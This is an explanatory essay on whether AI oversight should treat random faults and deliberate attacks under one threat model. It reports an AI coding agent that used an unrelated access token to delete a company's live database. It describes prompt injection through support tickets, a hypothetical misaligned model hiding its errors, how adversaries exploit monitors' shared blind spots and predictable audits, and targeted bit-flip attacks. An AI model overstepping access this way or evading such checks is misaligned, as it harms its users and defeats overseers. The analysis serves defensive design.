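# Random error and adversarial intent in AI oversight: one threat model or two?

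## What do random error and adversarial intent mean in AI oversight?

Oversight of an AI system consists of the people, tests, monitors and rules that watch the system and can correct or stop it. Designing it requires a threat model, a statement of what can go wrong, what causes it, and what knowledge and abilities that cause has. Engineers have traditionally kept separate models for accidents caused by worn parts, software bugs and tired operators, and for attacks by thieves, spies and saboteurs. AI systems make this division harder to keep because the same system can make mistakes, can follow a stranger's instructions to act against its owner, and might in principle pursue a goal its developer never gave it.

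An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how alike random error and adversarial intent can look from outside. On 24 April an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in staging, the separate copy where programmers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell the company's cloud provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume. The volume, which took nine seconds to delete, held both the live data and the backups.

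Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to the whole account, and a delete command sent through the programming interface took effect immediately, whereas Railway's web dashboard delayed the same command by 48 hours. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains and complained that Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab maintains that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had failed to make the choice obvious. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Railway had since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

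When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and fits it to the question. In the AI Incident Database, machine-generated labels for *Incident 1469* classify the event as "Unintentional" and as a lack of capability or robustness. Neither Crane's account nor Railway's points to an outsider or a hidden aim. But the same nine-second deletion could have come about differently, and three invented histories are useful to compare with the real one.

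In the mildest case, a stray particle flips a bit in memory, changing the volume's status flag from "live" to "staging". The agent mistakes the volume for a staging volume and deletes it. A random fault like this one is a failure whose timing and location do not depend on the checks meant to catch it, so the bit would have been just as likely to flip if a reviewer had been watching.

The agent might instead read customers' support tickets as part of its job and find one that contains an instruction to delete the volume. Researchers have shown that this route works. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a scenario from the security firm General Analysis in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets while the agent has database access that bypasses the usual row-by-row protections. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the database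 company Supabase, explains that the planted text directed the agent to steal private data by writing it where the attacker could read it. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes an attack closer to destruction, in which a prompt hidden in a ticket makes an agent encrypt every customer email in a database. These are demonstrations, but planted instructions also appear outside research. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. An agent that obeyed the ticket would be a manipulated model, one that someone else leads into harmful action through its inputs, training data or stored weights.

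The remaining history involves no outsider. Training left the model inclined to hide its past errors from its reviewers, and it deletes the volume because the database holds the record of those errors. The model is misaligned, in that it acts towards ends its developer did not intend. Its deletion and the one the ticket caused are both chosen failures, meaning failures that a person or a model selects because they cause harm or escape the checks.

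In each of these histories, Railway's servers receive the same valid command. The difference becomes apparent when somebody has to vouch for the agent in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose PocketOS had pointed to ten thousand earlier tasks without a destructive error. That record would be relevant to the flipped bit, but hardly relevant to the ticket if none of those tasks contained one. It would be ambiguous evidence about the model with something to hide, which might have had no reason to act until then.

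### Faults that nobody intends and anybody can use

The real event fits none of the invented histories well. Abdelwahab writes that an agent often does not distinguish production from staging, or misunderstands the difference, which would make the deletion the result of a persistent weakness. Three months later, a newer model was involved in a similar incident. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. The two incidents are what one would expect from a systematic fault, which is a defect of design or training that produces the same failure whenever its conditions recur, without anyone intending it. However, two incidents in different set-ups cannot prove a common defect.

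Systematic faults do not fit neatly into a division between error and intent. Nobody intends them, so sorting by intent groups them with random errors such as a flipped bit. But they recur, so an attacker can find and exploit them. For example, an attacker who had noticed that agents confuse staging with production could file a ticket with a plausible complaint about credentials that mentions an old staging volume. That might be enough to make an agent delete the database, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions would find nothing to block.

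*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. The one-in-a-million estimate may still be correct for the situations in which people measured the system, but the attacker creates a different situation.

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but it didn't link the PIN to the account number. An honest customer would never have noticed. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could put another person's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and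 withdraw that person's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing. A random magnetic error could have done the same damage only by changing one valid account number into another. The case was not unusual. In surveys of banking systems and utility meters cited in the paper, the great majority of actual security failures came from the opportunistic use of blunders in design and management.

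"Programming Satan's Computer" contrasts two computers. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, fails by bad luck. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an opponent, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham were writing about cryptographic protocols, exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which machines establish who they are talking to. Even programs this short are hard to get right. One published protocol had a disastrous flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham co-designed, had a flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen. They close by proposing that practice with Satan's computer may help engineers build fault-tolerant systems for Murphy's. They don't test this hope, but the case for a single threat model starts with it.

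### Safety, security and the misaligned model

Engineers already had names for the two concerns, safety and security. Qi and colleagues recount how nuclear negotiators and treaties separated safety (preventing accidents) from security (stopping malicious actors). In aviation, safety staff enforce standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while security staff screen passengers and strengthen cockpit doors. Separating the two let the United States share nuclear safety techniques with other countries more freely than security techniques, which might reveal weaknesses in its own systems. The distinction comes less naturally in Chinese and Russian, which each have one word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*).

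Qi and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security in two ways. By objective, safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. By threat model, safety deals mostly with accidents and security with adversaries. The two criteria usually give the same classification, but the planted ticket is an exception, since it begins as a breach of the agent's security and ends with car-rental customers at a counter that has no record of them. The paper places people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun in a grey area between accident and attack.

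Qi and colleagues ask developers to judge each safeguard separately under each threat model. Training a language model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get round the refusal) defeat it, so a reviewer who thinks only of attackers will reject an inexpensive and useful measure. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition in which a defence that attackers had already broken still made a classifier more robust to ordinary image corruption. Resisting attacks can also conflict with preventing accidents, as when training against attacks lowers accuracy on everyday inputs. Their best evidence on the opposite mistake, thinking only about accidents, comes from medicine. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure that makers of medical devices considered cybersecurity, although a risk-management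 rule was already in force. This shows that a general duty to manage risk can leave attackers out, but it is weaker evidence against a single threat model that explicitly includes attackers from the start.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent alone. AI safety is the avoidance of unintended harm, and AI security is resilience against intentional attack. The paper illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob computes it again on arrival. An eavesdropper, Eve, can cause the same harm by altering the text deliberately, but the checksum gives almost no protection against her because she can compute a new one to match. Alice needs an authentication code to protect against Eve, because nobody can compute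 the code without a key that only Alice and Bob hold.

Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives under safety, alongside software bugs, and the adversaries they list (hackers, criminal organisations, states, malicious insiders) are all human. Qi and colleagues likewise count "uncontrolled rogue AIs" as a long-term safety concern. This seems right about the origin of the problem, since nobody meant the model to acquire the aim, and a defect of training is a systematic fault. But if a misaligned model sits on the line between Alice and Bob, can work out how the check operates, and has an aim that altering the message would serve, it can do exactly what Eve does. The checksum then fails for the same reason, even though the developer never intended the model to have that aim.

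Not every misaligned model would be in that position. A model might lack the ability to deceive anyone, or its unintended aim might give it no reason to. Qi and colleagues mention an intermediate case, a robot that is supposed to keep a room free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. The robot needs no concept of an overseer to do this, but it disables the one sensor that would have reported the failure, which a random fault would do only by coincidence. A training defect can therefore resemble an adversary in some ways before the model has anything one would comfortably call intent.

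### Merge, separate, or share the harms

One response is to merge the two. Qi and colleagues cite work by Dan Hendrycks and others that treats many security problems as part of AI safety, and an essay by Joseph Thacker that treats safety as part of security. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also counts malicious use within safety. Putting both under one heading does not give them a common threat model, however. Anderson and Needham hint at a stronger argument for merging, that a designer who plans for an opponent will also have covered accidents. An overseer at PocketOS would then not need to know whether error or adversarial intent lay behind the delete command. The drawback is that every safeguard would be judged against the hardest case, including simple ones that stop only ordinary mistakes.

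Those who favour keeping the two separate reply that they require different tools and different people. Lin and colleagues define them separately. Research funding has also been divided this way. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded that work under another programme. Heidy Khlaaf, whom Qi and colleagues cite, separates alignment from both system safety and security, and Google DeepMind lists misuse, misalignment and mistakes among four areas of risk. Separation keeps either concern from crowding out the other, but it is poorly suited to problems that involve both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge such problems when they describe attackers exploiting a model's safety flaws, such as a predictable bias or a tendency to be too trusting. They therefore call for unified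 management, with tests for both kinds of weakness and monitoring for both dangerous anomalies and signs of intrusion.

That brings them near a compromise, in which overseers keep one list of harms but require separate evidence for each kind of cause. "Live database deleted" would appear once on the list, alongside a measured rate for random faults, a search for the conditions that trigger systematic ones, and the results of a determined attempt to cause the deletion on purpose. Qi and colleagues come closest to this, with a single risk management programme and separate verdicts on every safeguard. The compromise takes more work than either alternative, and someone must decide which evidence to require for a misaligned model, when its origin suggests one kind and its conduct may suggest another.

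The dispute is about two questions. The first is whether, given a fixed list of harms, an overseer can use a single threat model for random faults, systematic faults and deliberate failures. That model would describe what causes the harms and what knowledge and capabilities those causes have. The second is whether a safety case based on evidence about failures that nobody intended still supports its conclusion when a person or a model causes failures deliberately.

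## What changes when failures are chosen instead of random?

A safety case has to put a limit on the harm that gets past the checks. That harm depends on how often the system fails and on how likely the checks are to miss a failure when one comes:

rate of undetected harm = failure rate × probability that the checks miss the failure

The rate of undetected failures is the failure rate times the chance that the checks miss a failure, for accidents and attacks alike. Checks miss some types of failure more often than others. Random faults arise without regard to the checks, so their chance of being missed is an average over all types, weighted by how common each type is. An attacker, whether a person or a model, will pick a type that the checks tend to miss, so the chance becomes the maximum over the types the attacker can find and bring about. The attacker also controls the failure rate, and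 may hold it at zero during a test and raise it afterwards.

Suppose that type t makes up a share q(t) of random faults and that the checks miss it with probability m(t). Random faults that arrive at rate r go undetected at rate r × Σ q(t)m(t). Failures that an adversary causes at rate c go undetected at a rate of up to c × max m(t), where the maximum covers only the types the adversary can cause. An adversary who can trigger only the failures that the checks catch best may do less harm than random faults do. When the adversary can cause a wider range of types, the maximum of m(t) can be thousands of times the average.

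Suppose an agent performs ten million tasks and fails on one in every 1,000, for a total of 10,000 failures. Two checks examine each action, and each misses 1% of failures. If the misses are independent, both checks miss one failure in 10,000, so about one failure goes undetected.

Now suppose the two checks share a blind spot covering 0.5% of failure types, such as deletions made through an interface that neither monitors. Their other misses are independent, and each check still misses 1% of failures overall, so testing either one alone gives the same result as before. But about 50 of the 10,000 random failures now go undetected, nearly all of them from the blind spot. This could happen if one AI model checked another and their errors were correlated. If someone instead chooses all 10,000 failures from the blind spot, all of them get through, even though the checks have not changed.

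Independence between checks helps less than it seems to when someone chooses the failures. If the type of failure determines whether a check misses it, independent checks still miss a few of the same types (one in 10,000 in this example), and someone who finds one of those types can get it through every time. If each miss is instead a matter of chance, as with a reviewer who looks away 1% of the time regardless of what is on the screen, every type of failure is equally likely to get through. The highest chance of getting through then equals the average, and the chooser can only try again.

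An attacker can get through just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 - (1 - p)^n. Against a single check that misses 1% of the time, an attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. Against both checks, with p at one in 10,000, an even chance takes about 6,900 attempts and a 99% chance takes about 46,000. The same formula applies to accidents, but an attacker decides how many attempts to make, can stop at the first success, and may learn from blocked attempts how to make the next one more likely to work.

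The overseer can respond by limiting n. If the overseer cuts off an attacker after ten blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of getting past both checks stays near 0.1%. But an attacker's blocked attempts may be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. In the example, the checks catch almost 10,000 honest failures, and shutting the agent down after every ten would soon make it unusable.

### Checksums, noisy channels and a shared secret

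The checksum that Alice attached to her message to Bob shows the gap between average and maximum at its widest. A 32-bit checksum can take about 4.3 billion values, so a heavily corrupted message will match its checksum by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. Eve can recompute the checksum after changing the message, so her version passes the check every time. With a 32-bit authentication code, she has to guess the value without the key, which brings the maximum down to the average, about one in 4.3 billion per guess. In practice engineers use longer codes because Eve can guess more than once.

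An authentication code proves only that someone with the key produced the message. It doesn't protect Bob if Alice herself sends something harmful. The PocketOS agent was in Alice's position, since its delete command carried a valid token.

The same gap appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, trace two schools of thought back to the field's beginnings. Claude Shannon treated the channel as a random process with known probabilities, which in the simplest case flips each bit independently with probability p. His model leads to an average-case guarantee, a bound on how often failure occurs over a stated distribution of situations. Richard Hamming limited only the number of errors and let them fall in the worst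 possible places. This leads to a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every situation in a stated set, no matter how the situation was chosen.

In Shannon's model, where the channel flips each bit at random with probability p, the best achievable rate (the share of transmitted bits that carry the message) is 1 - H(p), where H(p) = -p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂(1 - p). If a quarter of the bits are flipped at random, about 19 of every 100 transmitted bits can still carry the message. If an opponent chooses which quarter to flip, the achievable rate falls to zero as messages grow longer.

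A code with many codewords must contain some that differ in no more than about half of their positions. An opponent can flip half of those differing positions, about a quarter of the total, to produce a string exactly midway between two codewords, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender chose. Random noise that flips the same number of bits almost never hits the positions that would cause this confusion.

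Hamming's approach requires more redundancy, but it also protects against noise that nobody foresaw. Guruswami and Smith point out that some codes that work very well against independent errors fail badly when errors come in bursts. *On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* (2019) notes that bursts are common in reality, although Shannon's model makes them unlikely. A code designed to withstand an opponent would also handle bursts, up to its limit on the number of errors. This supports a single threat model built around the opponent, provided the designer can accommodate the redundancy.

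Lipton (1994), in *A New Approach To Information Theory*, found a way to avoid most of that loss. He explains in a later blog post, *Worst Case Complexity* (2009), that he found it hard to believe in a "genius" channel, which can read the whole message and compute without limit before choosing which bits to corrupt. A "dumb" channel, which corrupts bits at random, seemed too weak an assumption. He proposed an opponent in between, with limited computing power, and gave Alice and Bob a secret the opponent does not have.

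The secret is a random shuffle of bit positions and a random mask, a string of bits as long as the encoded message. Alice encodes her message with an ordinary code for random noise, shuffles the bits of the result, and then flips each bit wherever the mask has a one. The result looks like random bits to anyone without the secret. The opponent flips any bits it chooses, up to its limit. Bob then removes the mask and undoes the shuffle.

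Alice shuffles the encoded message X with a permutation π and combines the result with a mask R, sending π(X) ⊕ R, where ⊕ combines two strings so that a one in either flips the corresponding bit of the other. Bob receives π(X) ⊕ R ⊕ N, where N is the opponent's pattern of flips. He removes the mask and undoes the shuffle to get X ⊕ π⁻¹(N), which is the encoded message with the opponent's flips in scattered positions. Because the mask hid the shuffle, the opponent had to choose N without knowing where the flips would land. They therefore land at random, and the ordinary code can repair them. By Lipton's theorem, any rate a code achieves against the dumb channel can also be achieved against the limited opponent with a modest amount of extra computing.

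The limit on the opponent's computing power lets Alice and Bob avoid sharing a secret longer than the message. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009) describes how they can generate the shuffle and mask from a short private seed, which is safe only if the opponent cannot work backwards to the seed. *On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* argues that even Lipton's opponent is much more capable than real channels. That is plausible for a radio link, but it would be risky to assume that a capable AI model is also much weaker than Lipton's opponent.

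Guruswami and Smith show that the damage an opponent can do depends on what it can see. If it must choose which bits to flip before seeing the transmitted string, Alice can reach Shannon's rate using private coin tosses, without sharing a secret with Bob. If it can see each bit as it passes and flip more than a quarter of them, it can defeat every such scheme, even with no memory of earlier bits. The exception is when Bob will accept a short list of possible messages instead of a single one. The opponent may be equally malicious in both cases. An overseer could likewise ask what an opponent knows about the checks before asking what it wants.

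### Audits drawn at random

Lipton's scheme has a simple counterpart in oversight. Suppose an overseer can thoroughly review only 1% of the agent's ten million tasks. If the overseer reviews every hundredth task, an adversary who notices the pattern can put all the harm in the tasks between. If the overseer instead draws the tasks secretly and at random after the agent has acted, the adversary gains nothing by picking one task over another. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that the audit includes at least one of k harmful tasks is 1 - 0.99^k, the same as if the harm were accidental. That chance rises with each harmful task, reaching one half at 69 and 95% at about 300.

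Randomly selecting tasks for review protects the overseer only if the agent cannot learn the selection in time to use it. A selection made before the task can leak through anything the agent notices, such as slower responses or additional logging. A selection made afterwards works only if nobody can alter the records between the act and the review. Letting the agent keep the logs would therefore be a serious weakness.

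A random draw also doesn't help catch failures that the reviewer cannot recognise. Lipton could treat all errors alike because each was a flipped bit, and Bob's decoder could repair any of them once they were scattered, but an agent's failures differ in kind. In the earlier example, the two checks share a blind spot, so they could examine every task and still catch none of the 10,000 chosen failures.

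Assigning reviewers at random can help when their blind spots differ. If one of five reviewers always misses a certain type of failure and the other four always catch it, an adversary who can pick the reviewer gets that type through every time. With secret random assignment, it gets through one time in five. Random assignment has no effect on a blind spot that all five share.

A random audit also offers little protection against a single disastrous act. A 1% audit has a 1% chance of including it, and the review comes after the damage. Railway deleted the PocketOS volume in nine seconds. Random audits are better suited to harm that builds up over many tasks, such as a slow leak of customer records or a series of small weaknesses planted in code.

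### How attackers got past error-correcting memory

Engineers designed error-correcting computer memory to handle random faults, and attackers later tested it. The memory stores a few check bits beside each word of data. In the textbook design, each check bit records whether a particular selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and one further bit records this for the whole word. When a bit flips, the combination of check bits that no longer match identifies its position, and the memory controller flips it back. After two flips, the whole-word bit still matches but others don't, so the controller can detect the damage but not repair it. After three flips, the whole-word bit no longer matches. The controller then usually treats the error as a single flip, flips a fourth bit that was correct, and reports that it has repaired the word.

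This works very well against random faults, as a rough calculation shows. Nvidia makes most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, infer that its workstation cards keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, so a card with 48 gigabytes of memory holds about three billion protected words. Suppose that one bit a day flips somewhere on the card on average, independently of all other flips, and that the controller repairs the damage every night. With W words, two flips land in the same word about 1/(2W) times a day, or once in 16 million years. Three flips land in the same word about 1/(6W²) times a day, or once in 150 million billion years.

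Real memory is less reliable than this, because one physical disturbance can corrupt several neighbouring cells. But engineers can measure how often that happens and choose an error-correcting code accordingly.

Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory deliberately. Memory cells store bits as electric charge, and when a program reads one row of cells repeatedly and very quickly, charge can leak from the rows beside it. An attacker can use this to change data they have no permission to access. Researchers had known of the effect on ordinary processors for more than a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with its error correction switched off. Across the four banks (sections of the card's memory) it targeted, the attack could flip eight bits, each in a different row. It produced no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

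Flipping eight bits was enough to ruin image-recognition models. The models stored each weight, a number set during training, in 16 bits. Five of these bits form an exponent that sets the number's scale, and changing the exponent's top bit from zero to one multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. A flip there cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Flips in the less significant part of a weight changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

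The attackers could not predict which weight would sit on a weak cell, so they moved the model to a new place in memory for each attempt. On average, the most damaging of two attempts cut accuracy by a fifth, and the most damaging of eight cut it by more than 99%. A random fault is equivalent to only one such attempt, at a time unrelated to the victim's work.

Lin and colleagues judged that error correction would stop the attack with an acceptable slowdown, which they measured at 3% to 10% on AI workloads. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia was urging customers to switch error correction on, and SecurityWeek reported that Nvidia had told them this could prevent the attacks. The advice was sound on the evidence available then, because the researchers had produced only single-bit flips. But GPUHammer also mentioned that more than two flips in one word could cause the code to "correct"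 data wrongly. The defence held only because nobody could yet produce that many flips in one word.

GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack that appeared in August 2026, produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card with error correction off, against 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. In 387 cases two flips fell in the same 16-byte word, and in 2 cases three did. Because these counts were taken with error correction off, they show only what the error-correcting code would have had to handle. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reported them as results with error correction on.

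The researchers tested only the A6000 with error correction on, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not let them change the setting. They hammered four banks for about a day each and caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and 1 that it silently "repaired" into a wrong value. In the silent error, three bits flipped, and the card changed a fourth and counted the error as corrected, as expected from the textbook design. The calculation for independent random flips gave an expected wait of 150 million billion years for an event of this kind.

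The detected errors were dangerous too. A detected error forces a reset of the whole card, so an attacker who causes one an hour can keep other users from getting their work done. The card also keeps running programs for about ten milliseconds after it detects an error, and an attacker's program can use the corrupted data during that time. Detection had been good enough for random faults because no program was written to exploit them. Lin and colleagues used both the silent error and detected ones to take full control of the host computer, though the attack with detected errors also needed a common memory protection to be switched off.

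Error correction still helps against a deliberate attack. The GPUThor attack took control of a machine with an A6000 in about a minute when error correction was off, but with it on, the researchers first needed about four days to search for usable errors. An administrator may also notice the surge of corrected errors that hammering causes, and in one run the card flagged itself as faulty within 18 hours. However, an attacker can use the count of corrected errors to find weak cells, and the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand. OSG (2026), which issues security notices to a network of research computing sites, passed on Nvidia's revised guidance to keep error correction on and also isolate memory access. It said that a driver update alone would not be a complete fix.

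Codes that repair more flips per word would make the attack harder, but they would use more memory and reduce speed. Lin and colleagues also suggest integrity protections that detect altered data. Some of these use cryptography, so they resemble Alice's authentication code more than her checksum. Their attack failed to flip any bits on the newer types of card they tried, so the danger varies a good deal with the hardware.

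### Flipped bits in language models

Language models have billions of weights, and flipping any one bit at random is unlikely to matter much. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits of OPT-125M, a small language model, or roughly 200,000 bits at once. In most of their 500 trials, the model still predicted text about as well as before. It broke down in 26 trials, or 5.2%.

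Liu and Chen then analysed representative breakdowns and found single bits that could reproduce them. In the cases they traced, these bits belonged to weights that multiply an unusually large signal inside the model, about thirty times the size of its neighbours, so a small change to the weight caused a large error in the output. If each breakdown comes from one such bit, a failure rate of 5.2% implies roughly 180 critical bits among some 680 million, so a random flip will almost certainly miss them all.

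An attacker with a copy of the model can search for damaging bit flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) calculated which weights most affected a model's errors and tested the most promising flips. Flipping one chosen bit reduced the score of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 77% to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. They found 40 bits in that model that could each push its score below 25%, and there may be more because they tested only a short list of candidates. They considered only flips that kept the altered weight within the normal range for its part of the model, so a monitor that looked for abnormally large weights would miss all of them, though it would catch many random flips.

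The attackers in this study knew everything about the model and could flip any bit they chose. A Rowhammer attacker may have neither advantage. GPUThor could flip about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000, so any particular critical bit would probably be in a cell the attacker couldn't flip until they moved the model in memory, as GPUHammer did. These limits determine which failures an attacker can cause, and they can change quickly. A year earlier, researchers had found only a handful of usable bits on the same card.

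Liu and Chen rank attackers by how much they know. The least informed attacker knows nothing about the model and can only flip bits at random, and Liu and Chen use the same tests for this attacker as for cosmic rays. The second knows the weights, and the third also knows the defence. Their defence mixes the model's internal signals so that no weight multiplies an exceptionally large signal. It prevented every breakdown in 1,000 trials with random flips on the models tested, and it raised the number of bits that a fully informed attacker must change to reproduce a given one-bit failure from one to thousands. The defence works against both random and chosen failures because it brings the damage from flipping the worst bit closer to the damage from flipping an average one. However, it covers only the main weight matrices, and an attacker might target other values, such as the scale factors that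 apply to whole groups of weights.

A flipped bit can also change how a model behaves without disabling it. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied this in 6,814 runs of AI agents on 218 tasks, with three models and three sets of tests. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, because common error-correcting memory would have repaired a single flip. The fault stayed in place for the whole run. They ran every task 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one, drawing a new fault each time.

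Most effects were small. On a set of smart-home commands, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Sometimes a fault garbled an agent's command to a tool, and the agent detected that nothing had happened and retried successfully. Other faults made a model repeat one fragment of text until it reached its output limit, and no agent recovered from that. These failures are easy to spot. A few faults produced fluent, well-formed actions with a wrong number or the wrong recipient, which are much harder to catch.

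Rubey and colleagues also measured how often agents obeyed a prompt injection, a planted instruction like the one in the support ticket, and how often they took a harmful action in scenarios that gave them the opportunity:

| Model | Prompt injections that succeeded, without → with a fault | Harmful actions, without → with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
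| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

Random faults hardly affected prompt injection. The rate of harmful actions rose by nine percentage points in Qwen3.6-27B and fell slightly in the other two models. The rise may be due to chance. All the fault-free figures for harmful actions are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that they come from very few runs. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

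The researchers then chose a fault that had arisen at random in Qwen3.6-27B and had caused a prompt injection to succeed, and replayed it across all the prompt-injection tests. The success rate of the injections rose from 31% to 43%, and in tests set in the workplace chat program Slack it rose from 57% to 92%. Because the researchers chose the fault for its effect, the result is little evidence of how often radiation would do the same. It does indicate what an attacker could gain by trying out faults on a private copy of the model and keeping the most effective one. An overseer who tested the altered model only on its ordinary work would have had no reason for alarm, since it completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56% before.

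## How does Byzantine fault tolerance cover both, and at what cost?

Engineers who build a computer system from several machines can avoid predicting how a machine will fail. They assume a limit on the number of faulty machines, but not on what a faulty machine may do. This unrestricted failure is called a Byzantine fault, and it includes sending conflicting information to different parts of the system. A design that tolerates Byzantine faults works the same way whether a stray particle, a bug or an intruder caused them, which makes it the clearest engineering example of a single threat model.

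The term "Byzantine" comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They were working on reliable computers, with funding from NASA and the US missile defence programme. The usual way to make a computer reliable is to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. This works only if all the non-faulty processors start from the same input, but each piece of input comes from a single device, such as a radar, and a faulty device can send different values to different processors. Connecting the processors to one wire does not fix this, because some may read a weak signal as a zero and others as a one.

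The traitors in the story were a way of explaining this engineering problem, which the three had already solved in 1980. Lamport recalls in his note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that the main reason for the 1982 paper was to give the problem its new name.

### Three generals and four

A commander uses messengers to send his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of these officers, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

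With three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered a retreat. Lieutenant 1 must obey a loyal commander, so he must attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order he received and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things, and further discussion will not help if the traitor lies consistently.

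With four generals, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority among the order he received and the two relayed to him. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander ordered an attack, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack", so they attack whatever Lieutenant 3 tells them. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay their orders faithfully. They end up with the same three orders and make the same decision, though it may be a bad one. If there is no majority, they retreat by default.

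Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. To see why, suppose nine generals could cope with three traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of three of the nine, and a single traitor among them would control only three parts. The three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. If a disloyal commander sends conflicting orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see his signature on each, and know he is the traitor. They can then apply the same fallback rule. The method extends to any number of traitors.

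However, the choice of signature depends on the cause of the fault. For random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest treating the message as a number M, multiplying it by a secret odd number K, and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor that does not hold K has about one chance in P of producing the right signature. But a person who sees one odd-numbered message and its signature can work out K and then sign anything. If P were 16, for example, a message of 3 with a signature of 15 would reveal that K was 5. Lamport and colleagues turn to cryptography to guard against what they call a "malicious intelligence". Their algorithm can cover both error and intent, but only if the designer uses the stronger signature. Alice faced the same choice between a checksum and an authentication code.

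### Why two faults need seven machines

Signed messages also work only if a lieutenant knows when to stop waiting for one, which requires a limit on message delays and clocks that roughly agree. On the internet, an attacker can break this limit by delaying messages, which is usually easier than taking over a machine. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, therefore designed a protocol that never gives a wrong answer because of a delay. It relies on timing only to keep making progress, which requires that delays do not grow indefinitely, a form of partial synchrony. Under this assumption, tolerating f arbitrary faults takes 3f + 1 machines even with authenticated messages, whereas tolerating f crashes takes 2f + 1.

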